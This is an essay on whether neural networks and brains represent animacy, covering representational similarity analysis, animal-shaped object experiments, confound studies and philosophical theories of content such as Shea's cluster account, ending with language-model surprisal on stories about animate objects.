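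The networks' scores on the animacy table are weaker evidence that they represent animacy than they might seem. A cow mug is inanimate like an ordinary mug, but it also shares the ordinary mug's size, material and function. Learning to name objects could therefore lead a network to group the two mugs, whether or not it represents that neither is alive. The main scores also come from the output layer, which has one unit for each of the 1,000 classes, so similarity there partly reflects whether the network would give two pictures similar names. But every layer grouped pictures more by animacy than by appearance, so the hidden layers also grouped the look-alikes with objects.

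The brain's animate cluster is no easier to interpret. Earlier evidence suggested that animals fall along a continuum there instead of forming one sharply separated group. In *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019) found that two properties together fully explained this continuum: how many typical animal features an animal had and how far people regarded it as an agent. *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* attributes the apparent continuum to animals' resemblance to human faces and bodies. *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* treats looking like an animal, having agency, being able to move and being unpredictable as separate dimensions. The last two explained some of the activity even in primary visual cortex, where one would hardly expect to find a concept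 of living things.

### Trying to make networks group look-alikes with animals

The difference may arise because brains have feedback connections, which the two networks lacked. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, tested this by recording electrical activity from the scalp, which shows when a response occurs. Look-alikes at first produced activity very similar to that for animals. Signs that they were objects were weaker and came later. Since the animal-like response came first, feedback probably did not cause it.

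In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (2024), Duyck, Costantino and colleagues tested this and several other explanations by changing how networks were built or trained. They showed the networks 99 pictures, 33 each of animals, objects and look-alikes, including the 27 from the 2019 study. All the networks in the table are versions of AlexNet except CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to connect pictures with text.

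| Network | Animacy table | Appearance table |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Retrained to separate animals from objects | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Retrained to separate faces, bodies and objects | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Trained to rely on shape more than texture | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Trained on more everyday categories | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Feedback connections added | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.37 | 0.36 |
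| Retrained to class look-alikes as animals | 0.16 | 0.57 |

Image networks tend to rely on surface texture where people rely on shape, so a network might have grouped the cow mug with the ordinary mug because both are shiny and smooth. But the row for shape and texture shows that training on shape did not move the look-alikes towards the animals, though it should have if texture were the whole explanation.

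Only the last network clearly grouped look-alikes with animals. It also best matched the front part of the brain region, although its correlation was just 0.18, compared with 0.08 for standard AlexNet. Duyck and colleagues suggest that people may learn the same grouping in childhood, when they often meet toy animals before real ones. They also consider an evolutionary explanation, since it may be safer to mistake an object for an animal than an animal for an object. The experiment shows that a network can learn this grouping when trained to, but it doesn't show how people acquire it.

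Some of these figures are also weaker evidence of the network's internal organisation than they appear. A network retrained on two classes has only two output units, and the correlation between two pairs of numbers can only be 1 or −1. Every distance is therefore 0 or 2, and the table shows little more than which class the network chose for each picture. Duyck and colleagues found the same trends, with smaller effects, in the layer before the output.

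CLIP placed look-alikes about halfway between animals and objects. A caption-writing program built on CLIP described the cow mug as "a coffee cup with a cow on it". The program mentioned both an animal and an object for seven of the nine look-alikes from the 2019 study, but it recognised only four as objects shaped like animals. It described one of the others as a large owl sitting on a table.

In a 2024 competition, the team behind Brain-Score, a platform for comparing networks with brain data, ran these pictures through a diverse collection of models. Like AlexNet, those models grouped look-alikes with objects. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) argues more broadly that more capable networks are not necessarily more like brains.

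*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, that training on very broad distinctions can bring image models' representations closer to people's. The distinction between animals and objects is about as broad as any, but when Duyck and colleagues retrained AlexNet on it, the look-alikes did not move towards the animals. They retrained only the last two layers, though, and a network trained on broad categories from the start might behave differently.

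### Matching tables from different features

Look-alikes separate being an animal from looking like one, two properties that usually occur together. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that many properties occur together in photographs, so two systems can have matching tables while responding to entirely different features.

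In the four-item example, suppose someone adds a dot to each picture, near the bottom for the animals and near the top for the objects. The dots are at (2, 1) for the cow, (3, 1) for the duck, (2, 9) for the mug and (4, 9) for the kettle. The distances between the dots, in the same order as in the earlier table, are 1.0, 2.0, 8.0, 8.2, 8.1 and 8.1. A system that records only the dot's position would therefore have a correlation of 0.98 with the brain's distances, almost as high as the network's, although it records nothing about the animals or objects themselves.

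Dujmović and colleagues ran a full version of this experiment with the human brain data from 2008. They took 910 pictures in six categories (human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artefacts), trained networks on 818 of them, and kept the original 92 for testing. They added a single pixel to each picture, in a position that depended on the picture's category. The positions followed the hierarchy of categories, so the pixels for animate things were closer to one another than to those for inanimate things, and the pixels for human and animal faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies.

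A network trained on these pictures classified new ones almost perfectly when the pixel was present and failed when it was absent, so it had learned to use the pixel and ignore the objects. Yet on pictures with the pixel, its table matched the human brain as well as the table of a network trained on ordinary photographs did. This result was an average over five arrangements of the pixels. When the researchers chose the pixels' positions at random instead, the network still classified the pictures almost perfectly, but its table matched the brain significantly less well.

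The researchers positioned the pixels using only the category hierarchy, without the brain data. Many real features may follow the same hierarchy. Dogs are closer to cats than to ships in shape, colour and texture, so two systems that each used a different one of these features could have similar tables. In a similar experiment with recordings from monkeys and 3,200 pictures, the researchers did fit the positions of small patches to the distances in the brain data, and the resulting networks again matched the brain as well as normal ones did.

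The score can also change with the choice of pictures. In their simplest simulation, each picture is a point with two coordinates. One system compares pictures by the distance between their points, and the other by the angle between the points as seen from the origin. The groups for birds and bicycles centre on (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are 9.9 apart and about 76° apart in direction, so both systems separate them. The groups for dogs and aeroplanes centre on (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are also 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction, so the second system doesn't separate them. The two systems' tables match closely for the first set of pictures and poorly for the second, although neither system has changed.

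Defenders of the method had already argued that it is useful because it leaves things out. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen's *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (2019) argues that two brain areas can spread the same information over their neurons in different ways, and that the difference may not affect a later area that uses the information. Dujmović and colleagues accept this but object that the method also leaves out which features of the picture produced the activity, which is often what researchers want to know.

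Dujmović and colleagues point out that when two systems have matching similarity tables, the match holds only for the pictures in the test. This limit remains even if we accept another possible defence, that a representation consists of nothing but similarities, so two systems with matching tables represent things in the same way by definition. Kriegeskorte's 2008 study showed that some simple features did not produce the clusters, but it could not rule out features that nobody tested.

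Dujmović and colleagues added their pixels deliberately, and they say they have not shown that hidden features explain any published match. AlexNet, though, comes close to a real example. Its later layers resembled human inferior temporal cortex on ordinary pictures, but it groups objects that look like animals with other objects, while the overlapping brain region groups them with animals. The match on ordinary pictures did not reveal this difference, because in those pictures being an animal and looking like one go together.

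To guard against such mistakes, Dujmović and colleagues recommend experiments that vary one feature at a time, a wider range of pictures, and more than one measure of similarity. Using several measures may help less than it seems, because researchers use well over 30 and many are closely related, as the neuroscientist Alex Williams explains in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*. For example, centred kernel alignment, which is on Dujmović and colleagues' list, is mathematically equivalent to representational similarity analysis once the latter includes a step that centres the data, so agreement between the two adds almost no evidence. Adding a single picture of a cow mug can reveal a difference that both measures would miss on ordinary photographs.

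## Theories on which clusters carry content

Some philosophers think that internal states get much of their content from how their state space is arranged, even though two systems can arrange the same photographs in similar ways while responding to different features of them. Paul Churchland proposed a version of this view for neural networks in the 1980s. Later versions specify more exactly which parts of the space carry content, what content each part has, and what would make that content false.

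### Concepts as regions of a state space

Churchland identified a concept with a region of a state space, and similarity of meaning with closeness in that space. Fodor and Lepore (1999) explain the idea in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* using his example of a space for faces. A face's position on each axis represents one feature, such as the width of its nose. Churchland drew three axes but thought people probably use at least 20. A typical example of a category, or prototype, lands well inside the category's region. McCauley (2013) writes in *Brainwork*, a review of one of Churchland's books, that many of Churchland's views on knowledge, explanation and conceptual change depend on this model.

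Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, point out that the proposal would explain why people tend to agree about which things are similar, and why they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in a 1992 book that the proposal works only within a single space. Suppose one network has 80 hidden units and another has 120. A position is a list of 80 numbers in the first and 120 in the second, so we cannot ask whether two positions are the same. Giving the networks equal numbers of units would not help much, because unit 7 in one may respond to different things from unit 7 in the other. To match units by meaning, we would need to know when two units mean the same thing, but the theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning. People's brains differ in their neurons too, so on this theory no two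 people could share a concept.

### Comparing networks that name colours

Laakso and Cottrell ignored the axes and correlated the two networks' tables of distances, as neuroscientists later did with brains and image networks. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling either space does not change the result, and the two networks can have different numbers of units.

Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of measurements of light at different wavelengths. They coded the samples in four ways and compared these codings to species with different sense organs.

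| Encoding | Input units | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Readings at 12 wavelengths, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | 96 | The same readings as eight-digit binary numbers |
| Gaussian | 60 | The same readings, each spread over five units |
| Sequential | 3 | The digits of the sample's number in a list sorted by colour |

For each encoding they trained five networks with three hidden units, starting from different random weights. The 627 samples gave 196,251 pairwise distances to compare. Between networks with the same encoding, these distances had correlations above 0.87. The correlations were above 0.8 across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings, and somewhat lower between these networks and the sequential ones. In a second experiment they varied the number of hidden units and again found similar arrangements.

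Some of this agreement existed before training. The real and Gaussian inputs had a correlation of nearly 1, so their matching hidden layers are unsurprising. The binary inputs are a better test, because their correlation with the other two was only about 0.6. The sequential inputs had almost no correlation with the rest, but their numbers followed a list sorted by colour, so each number was a strong clue to the correct label. All the networks also had to produce the same five labels, and separating the five colours would by itself make their tables of distances similar, much as the division between animals and objects did in the comparison of networks with brains.

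The experiment answers the objection that nobody could compare spaces with different axes. Laakso and Cottrell drew a stronger conclusion, that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distance relations to the other points in their own spaces. Churchland welcomed their results, and by 1998 he held that a point gets its content both from its position relative to other points that have content and from its causal relations to stable features of the world.

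### Matching distances and matching contents

Fodor and Lepore first objected that even a good measure of similarity in meaning would not be a theory of meaning, which should give the conditions under which a sentence is true. Lying in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Using similarity to explain behaviour raises the same problem. A landscape with a tiger in it may look very like one without, and much of the point of having a mind is to tell them apart. Any two things are similar in some respect, and a single number for similarity doesn't specify which.

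Fodor and Lepore also argued that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. In a neural space each axis gives the activity of one neuron, while in a semantic space each axis stands for a property, such as the width of a nose. Laakso and Cottrell compared neural spaces, which leaves open whether states that match in one kind of space also match in the other. Fodor and Lepore complained that Churchland gave no argument that they do.

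They offered a counterexample involving animacy. Suppose your space for concepts has only three axes, for hardness, colour and weight, and mine has those three plus animacy. We put rocks in the same place on the three shared axes, but I believe rocks are more animate than turtles. It would be odd to call our concepts of a rock similar just because they agree on those three axes.

This example counts against the idea, which Fodor and Lepore attribute to Churchland, that a small space keeps its contents when it forms part of a larger one. It is less effective against Laakso and Cottrell's measure. My extra axis would move rocks towards animals and away from bricks, so comparing all the distances would reveal at least part of the disagreement.

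Another of their examples is harder to answer. A pattern of activity in a small brain has the function of making the animal flee. If the same neurons are put into a bigger brain, with their connections to one another intact, the pattern may no longer have that function, because its function depends on what the other neurons do. Distances within a layer don't show whether the function has changed. The colour networks avoided this problem because they all received the same samples and had the same job. But then the samples and the job help determine the content, so distances alone are not enough.

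Churchland's appeal to causal relations with the world seems to concede that position in the space does not fix a concept's meaning by itself. Fodor and Lepore asked why the concept of a dog should not mean dog because of its causal relation to dogs, if the concept of red means red because of its causal relation to red things. Positions in the space would then not be needed to explain what concepts mean.

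### Clusters as vehicles

The arrangement of points could determine what the vehicles are, meaning which things in the network carry content, while their relations to inputs and outputs determine what those vehicles represent. Shea worked out a detailed theory along these lines in his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003). In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007), he continued the argument that philosophers should be explicit about what the vehicles are.

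Shea begins with the vehicles and sets four requirements for describing them:

1. The description must leave out the details of particular activation patterns and weights.
2. It must pick out something that could be the mechanism by which the network does its task.
3. It must be able to apply to other networks trained on the same task.
4. It must help to explain why the network succeeds on inputs that were not in its training set.

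Researchers usually looked for content in single units. On this view, each hidden unit represents a small feature, or microfeature, and a pattern across the layer represents a combination of these features. Researchers identify a unit's feature by finding what the inputs that activate it have in common. Often the only description that fits all of those inputs is a long list of alternatives, and the list can change when the network is retrained, as happened with NETtalk. Shea adds that, on this view, removing one unit would change the content of every pattern in the layer.

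Shea proposes that clusters are the vehicles that carry content. To find them, the researcher freezes the weights, presents the training samples again, keeps the ones the network classifies correctly, and groups their hidden vectors by distance. In the bolder version, all the points in a cluster count as the same vehicle, just as a computer might treat any voltage below 1.4 volts as a 0 and any higher voltage as a 1. In the more cautious version, the centres of the clusters are basic and other patterns are mixtures of them. Shea concedes that the voltage comparison is inexact, because later layers may respond to differences within a cluster. In that case, a full description has to include smaller clusters inside the larger ones.

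Networks with different hidden layers can share clusters, which satisfies the third requirement. Shea cites later work by Laakso and Cottrell on networks with between one and ten hidden units. The networks arranged the colours in much the same way unless they had fewer than three hidden units.

Shea also objects that the single-unit view assigns content even to an untrained network, because some list of inputs will activate each unit whatever its weights. He thinks clusters avoid this problem because training creates them, but Kolen found neat clusters in a recurrent network with random weights. Shea's theory would still not assign content to Kolen's clusters, because it counts only samples that the network classifies correctly after training. However, it could assign content to clusters that a trained network inherited from its random starting weights.

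The philosopher Andy Clark took a position between these two. He compared a fully interpreted cluster analysis to a competence theory, which describes what a system knows but not the steps by which it uses that knowledge. On this view, a cluster tree is a good summary of the network's knowledge, but its clusters need not be vehicles. For networks without feedback, Clark still assigned features to single units, though he admitted that these features were hard to describe. For networks with feedback, he looked instead to attractors, the states or paths towards which activity tends to settle. Shea agrees about networks with feedback and argues that clusters are the natural equivalent of attractors in simpler networks. He also uses Elman's tree as an example of clusters with content, but Elman's network has feedback, so on this view its vehicles should strictly be processes.

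### When clusters have content

Finding vehicles does not show that they represent anything. Shea argues that clusters have content when content is needed to explain how a network handles new inputs. He gives four conditions:

1. The network correctly classifies some samples whose input codes differ from all those in the training set.
2. The new samples fall into the same hidden clusters as training samples.
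3. They do so because they share some property with those training samples.
4. That property is relevant to the task.

An unpublished case that Shea takes from Clark shows how a network can fail these conditions. Researchers trained a network to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks. It did well on the original photographs but very badly on a new batch. The original tank photographs had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon. The network had learned to respond to the difference in light, which was a real property of the photographs but had nothing to do with tanks.

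The single-pixel networks that Dujmović and colleagues built would fail the last condition in the same way, even though their tables of distances matched the human brain's. Shea holds that if two networks have clusters and perform the same task, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's measure is sufficient for them to have the same content. The pixel networks suggest that a high score is not sufficient, and that the third and fourth conditions need to be checked separately.

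Shea argues that we need to bring in content because the input patterns alone cannot explain success on new samples, whose patterns differ from all the old ones. But a new pattern can differ from every old one and still be very close to some of them. If a new red sample gives almost the same readings as an old one, any network whose output changes gradually will probably classify it as red, and we can explain that without mentioning what the hidden layer represents. Shea's argument is stronger when the correct answers do not follow similarity in the inputs, so that the hidden layer has to bring together samples whose input codes are far apart.

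### Which property a cluster represents

The content of a cluster, on Shea's rule, is that the present sample has a certain property. The property must be common to the training samples in that cluster, distinguish them from samples in other clusters, and be causally or constitutively relevant to whether samples have the properties that the outputs represent. ("Constitutively" covers cases where one property is part of what it is to have another, as having strings is part of being a violin.)

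Suppose a network learns to label the instrument in a recording as violin, cello, flute or trumpet. Its hidden layer has two clusters, one of violin and cello recordings and the other of flute and trumpet recordings. Here is how some possible contents for the first cluster would fare.

| Possible content | Common to the cluster? | Distinguishes it from the other? | Relevant to naming the instrument? |
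|---|---|---|---|
| Made by a musical instrument | Yes | No | Yes |
| Made by a violin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recorded on a Tuesday | Yes, by accident | Yes, by accident | No |
| Made by a vibrating string | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last one passes all three tests, so the cluster represents that the recording is of a string instrument, even though no output unit stands for string instruments in general. Shea similarly takes NETtalk's hidden clusters to represent vowels and consonants, although the network's outputs were sounds.

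The network can now make different kinds of mistakes. If a muted trumpet lands in the string cluster and the network calls it a violin, both layers are wrong. If a cello lands in the string cluster and the network calls it a violin, only the output is wrong. A trumpet could even land in the string cluster and the network could still call it a trumpet by luck. Shea allows for such cases, though he accepts that the contents would not explain them. A purely informational account leaves out this kind of error.

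The rule depends on a prior idea of which properties are worth considering. If one cluster contains only red samples and the other only blue ones, every sample in the first is also "red or green", and that property passes the first two tests. Shea excludes such combinations because they do not appear in natural laws. He does not offer a theory of natural properties, and says that many other parts of philosophy need one too.

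A more ordinary ambiguity remains. If all the string recordings also began more softly than the wind recordings, "begins softly" could pass all three tests as well, and the rule would give no basis for choosing between it and "made by a vibrating string". Shea acknowledges that his theory does not solve every problem of this sort. Elman's nouns raise the same problem, because the animate ones also share a pattern of use.

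Unlike Churchland, Shea does not treat clusters as concepts in the usual sense. The content of the string cluster is a complete claim about whatever recording the network is receiving. The network cannot combine that cluster with others to form a claim about some other recording, as a person can with the concept of a string instrument. The cluster's content also depends on the people who trained the network. The outputs mean "violin" or "flute" because those people interpret them that way, and the hidden layer's contents depend on what the outputs mean. For animals, Shea suggests that evolution or learning from rewards could supply the purposes that human trainers supply here.

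In the thesis, the distances between clusters help to identify the clusters but are not part of their content. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the 2007 article differently, as holding that the relationships between clusters carry content.) Excluding distances from content helps with an objection by Calvo Garzón, who pointed out that two people know very different things about their grandmothers. If content depended on the whole arrangement of clusters, their concepts of a grandmother would hardly match. On Shea's rule, two networks can have clusters with the same content in quite different arrangements, as long as the same relevant property unites the samples in each cluster.

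### Why clusters and not some other structure

A hidden layer has many kinds of structure, and clusters may attract attention mainly because people find them easy to see. Shea defends the focus on clusters by arguing that they help a network classify. The network has to bring scattered inputs together into the right groups at the output, and moving them closer in the hidden layer is a step towards that. The next layer will treat nearby points alike whatever its weights are, but it needs the right weights to do the same for distant points.

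This guarantee applies only to points that are very close together, and the members of a cluster often are not. Networks can also work without compact clusters, and many of those that Muškardin and colleagues trained on formal languages did. For a layer that computes weighted sums, the groups only have to lie on the right sides of its boundaries, which they can do even if they are long, thin or scattered.

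Shea suggests a refinement he calls processing topography analysis. The researcher measures how much a small shift at each point changes the next layer's response, instead of relying on plain distance. Places where the response changes sharply become boundaries. The researcher can then merge clusters with no boundary between them and split any cluster that a boundary crosses.

In the earlier two-unit example, where the output depended on unit 1 and not on the visible clusters, this would put a boundary where unit 1 passes 0.52 and so group the four points by their unit 1 values.

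But Shea also recommends considering the possible contents when deciding which clusters to merge or split, so that each final cluster has a fairly simple content. Researchers who do this cannot cite the simplicity of the contents as evidence that they have found the real vehicles, because they chose the vehicles partly to make the contents simple.

Researchers can test the theory's predictions by intervention. They can remove a cluster's direction from the hidden layer by subtracting that component from every activation vector. If the cluster carries content, the network should fail on the samples that belonged to it and do about as well as before on the others. Where clusters combine, the effect should be more specific. In Shea's example, a network that treated something as a hairy, docile pet should treat it as just a hairy pet once the component for "docile" is gone. Deleting a unit that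 contributes to no cluster should make little difference.

Shea finds some support for this in a 1989 procedure by Mozer and Smolensky, who deleted the hidden units that mattered least to performance and then retrained the network. The smaller networks tended to perform better on new samples. Shea thinks this is because deleting units encourages clusters to form, but having fewer adjustable weights also makes it harder for a network to memorise its training set, which could also explain the result.

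### Whether the contents explain anything

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher William Ramsey accepted that we can describe such a network's states as symbolic representations but denied that these descriptions belong in a legitimate explanation of its behaviour. He and two colleagues had also argued that some networks perform simple cognitive tasks without any features that could correspond to beliefs. If people's brains work similarly, beliefs might turn out not to exist, like the celestial spheres of ancient astronomy.

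Haybron replied that networks of this kind can contain representations that explain behaviour. He was concerned with information stored in the weights, where each piece is spread over many connections that also store other information. The overlap seems a greater obstacle than the spread. When many people carry a piano upstairs together, their combined effort still explains how it got there. It is less clear how one stored fact can explain an output if every weight that stores it also stores a hundred others. Haybron argued that the overlap does not prevent stored information from being a cause.

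Clusters are a somewhat easier case, because on each occasion the hidden layer is in one particular state and an experimenter can change it. A related difficulty is that the exact activations and weights already determine the output, so the cluster may seem to have no effect of its own. Shea replies that the same is true of any description above the lowest level. The exact voltages in a computer determine what it does next, but it is still correct to explain the result by the 0s and 1s. If this objection succeeded, it would also rule out explaining what people do by what they think.

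If this reply is right, clusters can be causes, but it doesn't follow that they are causes in any given network. Geiger and colleagues propose a more demanding test. They hold that whether a network computes over representations depends on how well a simpler causal description, with a few variables in place of thousands of units, captures how the network works. For the instrument network, the simpler description might have one variable for whether an instrument is string or wind. If researchers changed the corresponding activity from string to wind and the network's answers did not shift towards flute and trumpet, the description would be wrong, however neat the clusters were.

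Even then, Ramsey could ask why the variable should be called "string" rather than "state 1", since the causal description works equally well with either label. Shea replies that the neutral label leaves out why the network keeps giving correct answers on new recordings. Those answers are correct because the recordings that produce state 1 come from strings. People who only want to predict the network's next output do not need this explanation.

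### Clusters compared with structural resemblance

Theories of structural resemblance retain Churchland's emphasis on relations between points. According to these theories, a set of internal states represents a domain because the relations among the states mirror relations among the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. A map that grouped towns correctly but put them in the wrong places would satisfy a pure cluster theory but not a theory of structural resemblance.

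Townsend's (2023) master's thesis, *Representation in Neural Networks*, compared several such accounts on networks built for the purpose. These included Shea's, another that identified vehicles with polytopes (flat-sided regions of the state space), and a third that relied on structural resemblance. Townsend extended Laakso and Cottrell's method and applied it to networks that recognised faces or sorted colours.

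The two tasks gave different results. In the face networks, the relations between categories could vary from one network to another, and they did not always follow any intuitive idea of which faces look alike. In the colour networks, the relations were consistent across a broad range of designs and matched the structure of human colour judgements. Townsend concludes that the colour results support structural resemblance. (Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, who supervised the thesis, developed one of the structural theories it evaluates.)

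The face results seem at least as important. If several networks recognise the same people but arrange them differently, a theory that ties content to the arrangement has to give those networks different contents. Shea's theory does not have to, provided that each network groups pictures by the same relevant property. Colours do have a structure of their own, with orange between red and yellow, and a network that reflected it would have something that separate clusters leave out. Structure may therefore carry content only in some domains. The colour match alone does not show that the networks use the structure, since a network can sort colours correctly without using the distance between red and blue.

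Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, give a more formal account of structural similarity. They start with two classifications, A and B, each consisting of individual items, types, and a record of which items belong to which types. An exact match between them, called an infomorphism, consists of two mappings. One, written f^, takes the types of A to types of B. The other, written fˇ, takes the items of B back to items of A. For every item b in B and every type a in A:

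fˇ(b) is of type a if and only if b is of type f^(a)

In the instrument example, A is the set of hidden vectors sorted by cluster, and B is the set of recordings sorted by family. Then f^ maps the first cluster to "string", and fˇ maps each recording to the hidden vector it produces. The condition holds if a recording lands in the first cluster exactly when it is of a string instrument. It fails here because the muted trumpet recording lands in the first cluster, though a trumpet is not a string instrument.

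Real systems make such mistakes, so Mamak and Miłkowski also define a looser match that allows degrees of membership and needs to hold for only some items and types. Almost any two classifications could meet this requirement alone somewhere, so they add conditions on the system that uses the match. It must refer to a target, identify the target's characteristics, and evaluate its information about the target, for example by checking whether several sources agree. They think these conditions also answer recent critics who deny that structural similarity can give content any causal role, because a system that detects a conflict between its sources changes what it is ready to do.

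They apply the account to representational similarity analysis and treat a match between two systems as evidence that such correspondences link them. They accept that a match alone cannot show that either system has a mechanism for representing.

Mamak and Miłkowski set a much stricter standard than Shea, who requires only that a cluster can misrepresent a sample. They also require that the system can respond to the possibility that it is wrong. Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks could not do this, because the error signal came from outside during training, and afterwards the networks had no second source to check an answer against. On Shea's theory their clusters could misrepresent a green sample as blue, but on Mamak and Miłkowski's they would probably not represent colours at all.

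## Whether the category is animacy or a pattern of word use

If a cluster represents something, we still have to work out what, because its members usually have several properties in common. In Elman's templates, for example, all ten animate nouns and none of the eight inanimate ones can come before "eat". ("Think" would not fit the group, because only the four human nouns come before it.)

Measuring information does not help us decide whether the category is animacy or a pattern of word use. Knowing which branch of the tree a noun is on removes 0.99 bits of uncertainty about either property, because the animate nouns are exactly the nouns that follow the pattern.

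### Shea's rule applied to Elman's network

Shea worked out his content rule for networks that classify things, but he extends it to other tasks, such as next-word prediction. In Elman's network, the samples are occurrences of words.

What the hidden layer represents depends on what the output units represent, and each output unit in Elman's network stands for one word. Activity in the "eat" unit therefore means that the next word will be "eat", not that anything is going to eat.

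We then collect the samples that the network gets right, which here would have to mean those for which its predictions are close to the true probabilities. Finally, we look for a property that the samples in the cluster share, that the others lack, and that is relevant to what the outputs represent.

| Possible content | True of all ten animate nouns? | False of all eight inanimate nouns? | Relevant to the next word? |
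|---|---|---|---|
| The word is a noun | Yes | No | Yes |
| It can come before "think" | No | Yes | Yes |
| It can come before "eat" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It names something animate | Yes | Yes | Only through Elman's choice of templates |

The property of coming before "eat" passes every test. Animacy has a weaker claim to relevance. Once we know which of the program's word lists a noun is on, finding out that it names a living thing does not change the probability of any next word:

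P(next word | list, animate) = P(next word | list)

The invented word "zog" also favours the reading in terms of use. "Zog" names nothing, living or otherwise, and all it shared with "man" was its place among other words. Yet its average vector landed among the human nouns. Shea requires a new sample to fall into a cluster because of a property it shares with the training samples, and here the only candidate is use. (The test does not meet all of his conditions, because Elman looked only at the hidden vectors and did not report how well the network predicted the word after "zog".)

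Shea describes the groups in this network as grammatical and semantic categories, including animate and inanimate nouns, but his rule seems to give them a narrower content.

### The case for animacy

A defender of the animacy reading can reply that animacy was one of the causes of the word order in the templates. Elman let "cat" but not "rock" come before "eat" because he knew that cats eat and rocks don't. The equation shows that animacy adds nothing once we know the lists, but a cause can act entirely through an intermediate step, in this case Elman's decisions. The reply is stronger for ordinary English, where millions of people write about animals eating because animals eat, and no single designer arranged the sentences.

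Another argument for animacy relies on Shea's requirement that contents be natural properties, the kind that could appear in laws. Animate nouns in the corpus can come before "eat", but they also usually begin sentences, and a verb usually follows them. Being animate would explain why these patterns occur together, whereas a list of the patterns would not. Shea illustrates natural properties with Ruth Millikan's theory of kinds. If one cat likes fish, other cats probably do too, and there is some real reason why what we learn about one cat applies to the others.

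Millikan's test excludes arbitrary combinations of properties, but patterns of word use can pass it too. She accepts copying as a real reason for similarity, as in the case of printed versions of Magna Carta, and speakers copy their uses of words from other speakers. The reason is even simpler in Elman's corpus, where "man" and "woman" behave alike because the program drew them from the same list.

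### Learning from text alone

The grounding objection applies to any network trained only on text, however large the corpus. Such a network learns how words relate to one another. If two words were swapped consistently throughout the text, as with "man" and "plate" in Elman's sentences, everything inside the network would stay the same. So nothing in the network connects the "animate" cluster to living things rather than to anything else that has the same arrangement. More text would add more relations between words, but it wouldn't supply that connection.

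This objection assumes that a network's present internal state must determine what it represents, and many philosophers reject that assumption for people. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to a person because of the history of its use, even if the speaker knows little about that person. Donald Davidson imagined a physical duplicate of himself that came into existence by accident, and argued that it would have no thoughts about anything because it had no history. Shea also holds that what a system represents depends partly on how it developed. On such a view, two identical networks could represent different things if one learned from ordinary English and the other from a community that used "plate" to mean a man.

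The history of the text explains how a text-only network could represent living things, but it does not show that any network does. That history includes both the animals and the habits of the people who wrote about them, so the category could still be either animacy or a pattern of word use.

Recent philosophical accounts of representation disagree about how much more a system needs. None of the four conditions in Yetman's (2025) account of language models mentions the senses, so a text-only model could meet them if it exploited information about animacy and this supported robust behaviour. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) require a system to evaluate its information about a target. A text-only model could compare passages with each other but could not check them against an actual animal.

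Results are mixed on how much information word use carries about animacy. Vivian Li, who was not involved in the study of active and passive clauses, used word vectors to rank nouns and pronouns by animacy and compared the rankings with human ratings in *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy* (2025). The results supported using this method to approximate human perception. But Punzo and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Lucy and Gauthier in which animacy was hard to recover reliably from word vectors.

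Some words are easier to identify from sentence structure than from seeing the scene in which they are spoken. Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, describe an experiment in which adults watched silent videos of mothers playing with their children and guessed a word that the mothers had said. The adults identified 45% of the nouns but only 15% of the verbs, and for a third of the verbs nobody ever guessed correctly. When they saw only the grammatical structure of the sentences, they identified 51.7% of the verbs. Verbs such as "see" and "want" were among the hardest to guess from the videos and the easiest to guess from the structure. Since thinking and wanting are central to animacy, text may provide some of the best evidence about it. However, these adults already knew English and had years of experience of wanting things.

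### Stories about an oar that cries

Researchers need cases where animacy and typical word use conflict to separate the two. In 2006, Mante Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum used Dutch stories in which objects behaved like people. They measured the N400, an electrical brain response that is stronger when a word does not fit what came before. After a story about a singing, dancing peanut that had just met a girl, "the peanut was in love" produced a weaker response than "the peanut was salted".

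Hanna and colleagues repeated this work with language models. They replaced the N400 with surprisal, which is higher when a model gives a word a lower probability:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding text)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The researchers tested ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families, ranging from 117 million to about 30 billion parameters. They translated the Dutch stories into English and also used English stories from a 2019 study by Megan Boudewyn and colleagues.

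The table compares the models with people. In the first experiment, a nurse talks to a sailor or to an oar, and responses are measured at the first, third and fifth mentions of the sailor or oar. In the second, a diamond tells a girl about its habits, and the story then describes it as "foolish" or "valuable". The third measures responses to early words that imply a character is animate, such as those describing the smile on a lucky peanut's face.

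| Experiment | Stories | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor or oar | 60 | No detectable difference by the third mention | No significant difference in four of ten models by the third mention |
| Foolish or valuable diamond | 60 | Weaker response to "foolish" | Lower surprisal for "foolish"-type words in all ten |
| Lucky fellow or lucky peanut | 120 | Sharp drop between the first two sentences for the peanut | Slight drop, with a significant gap remaining in all ten |

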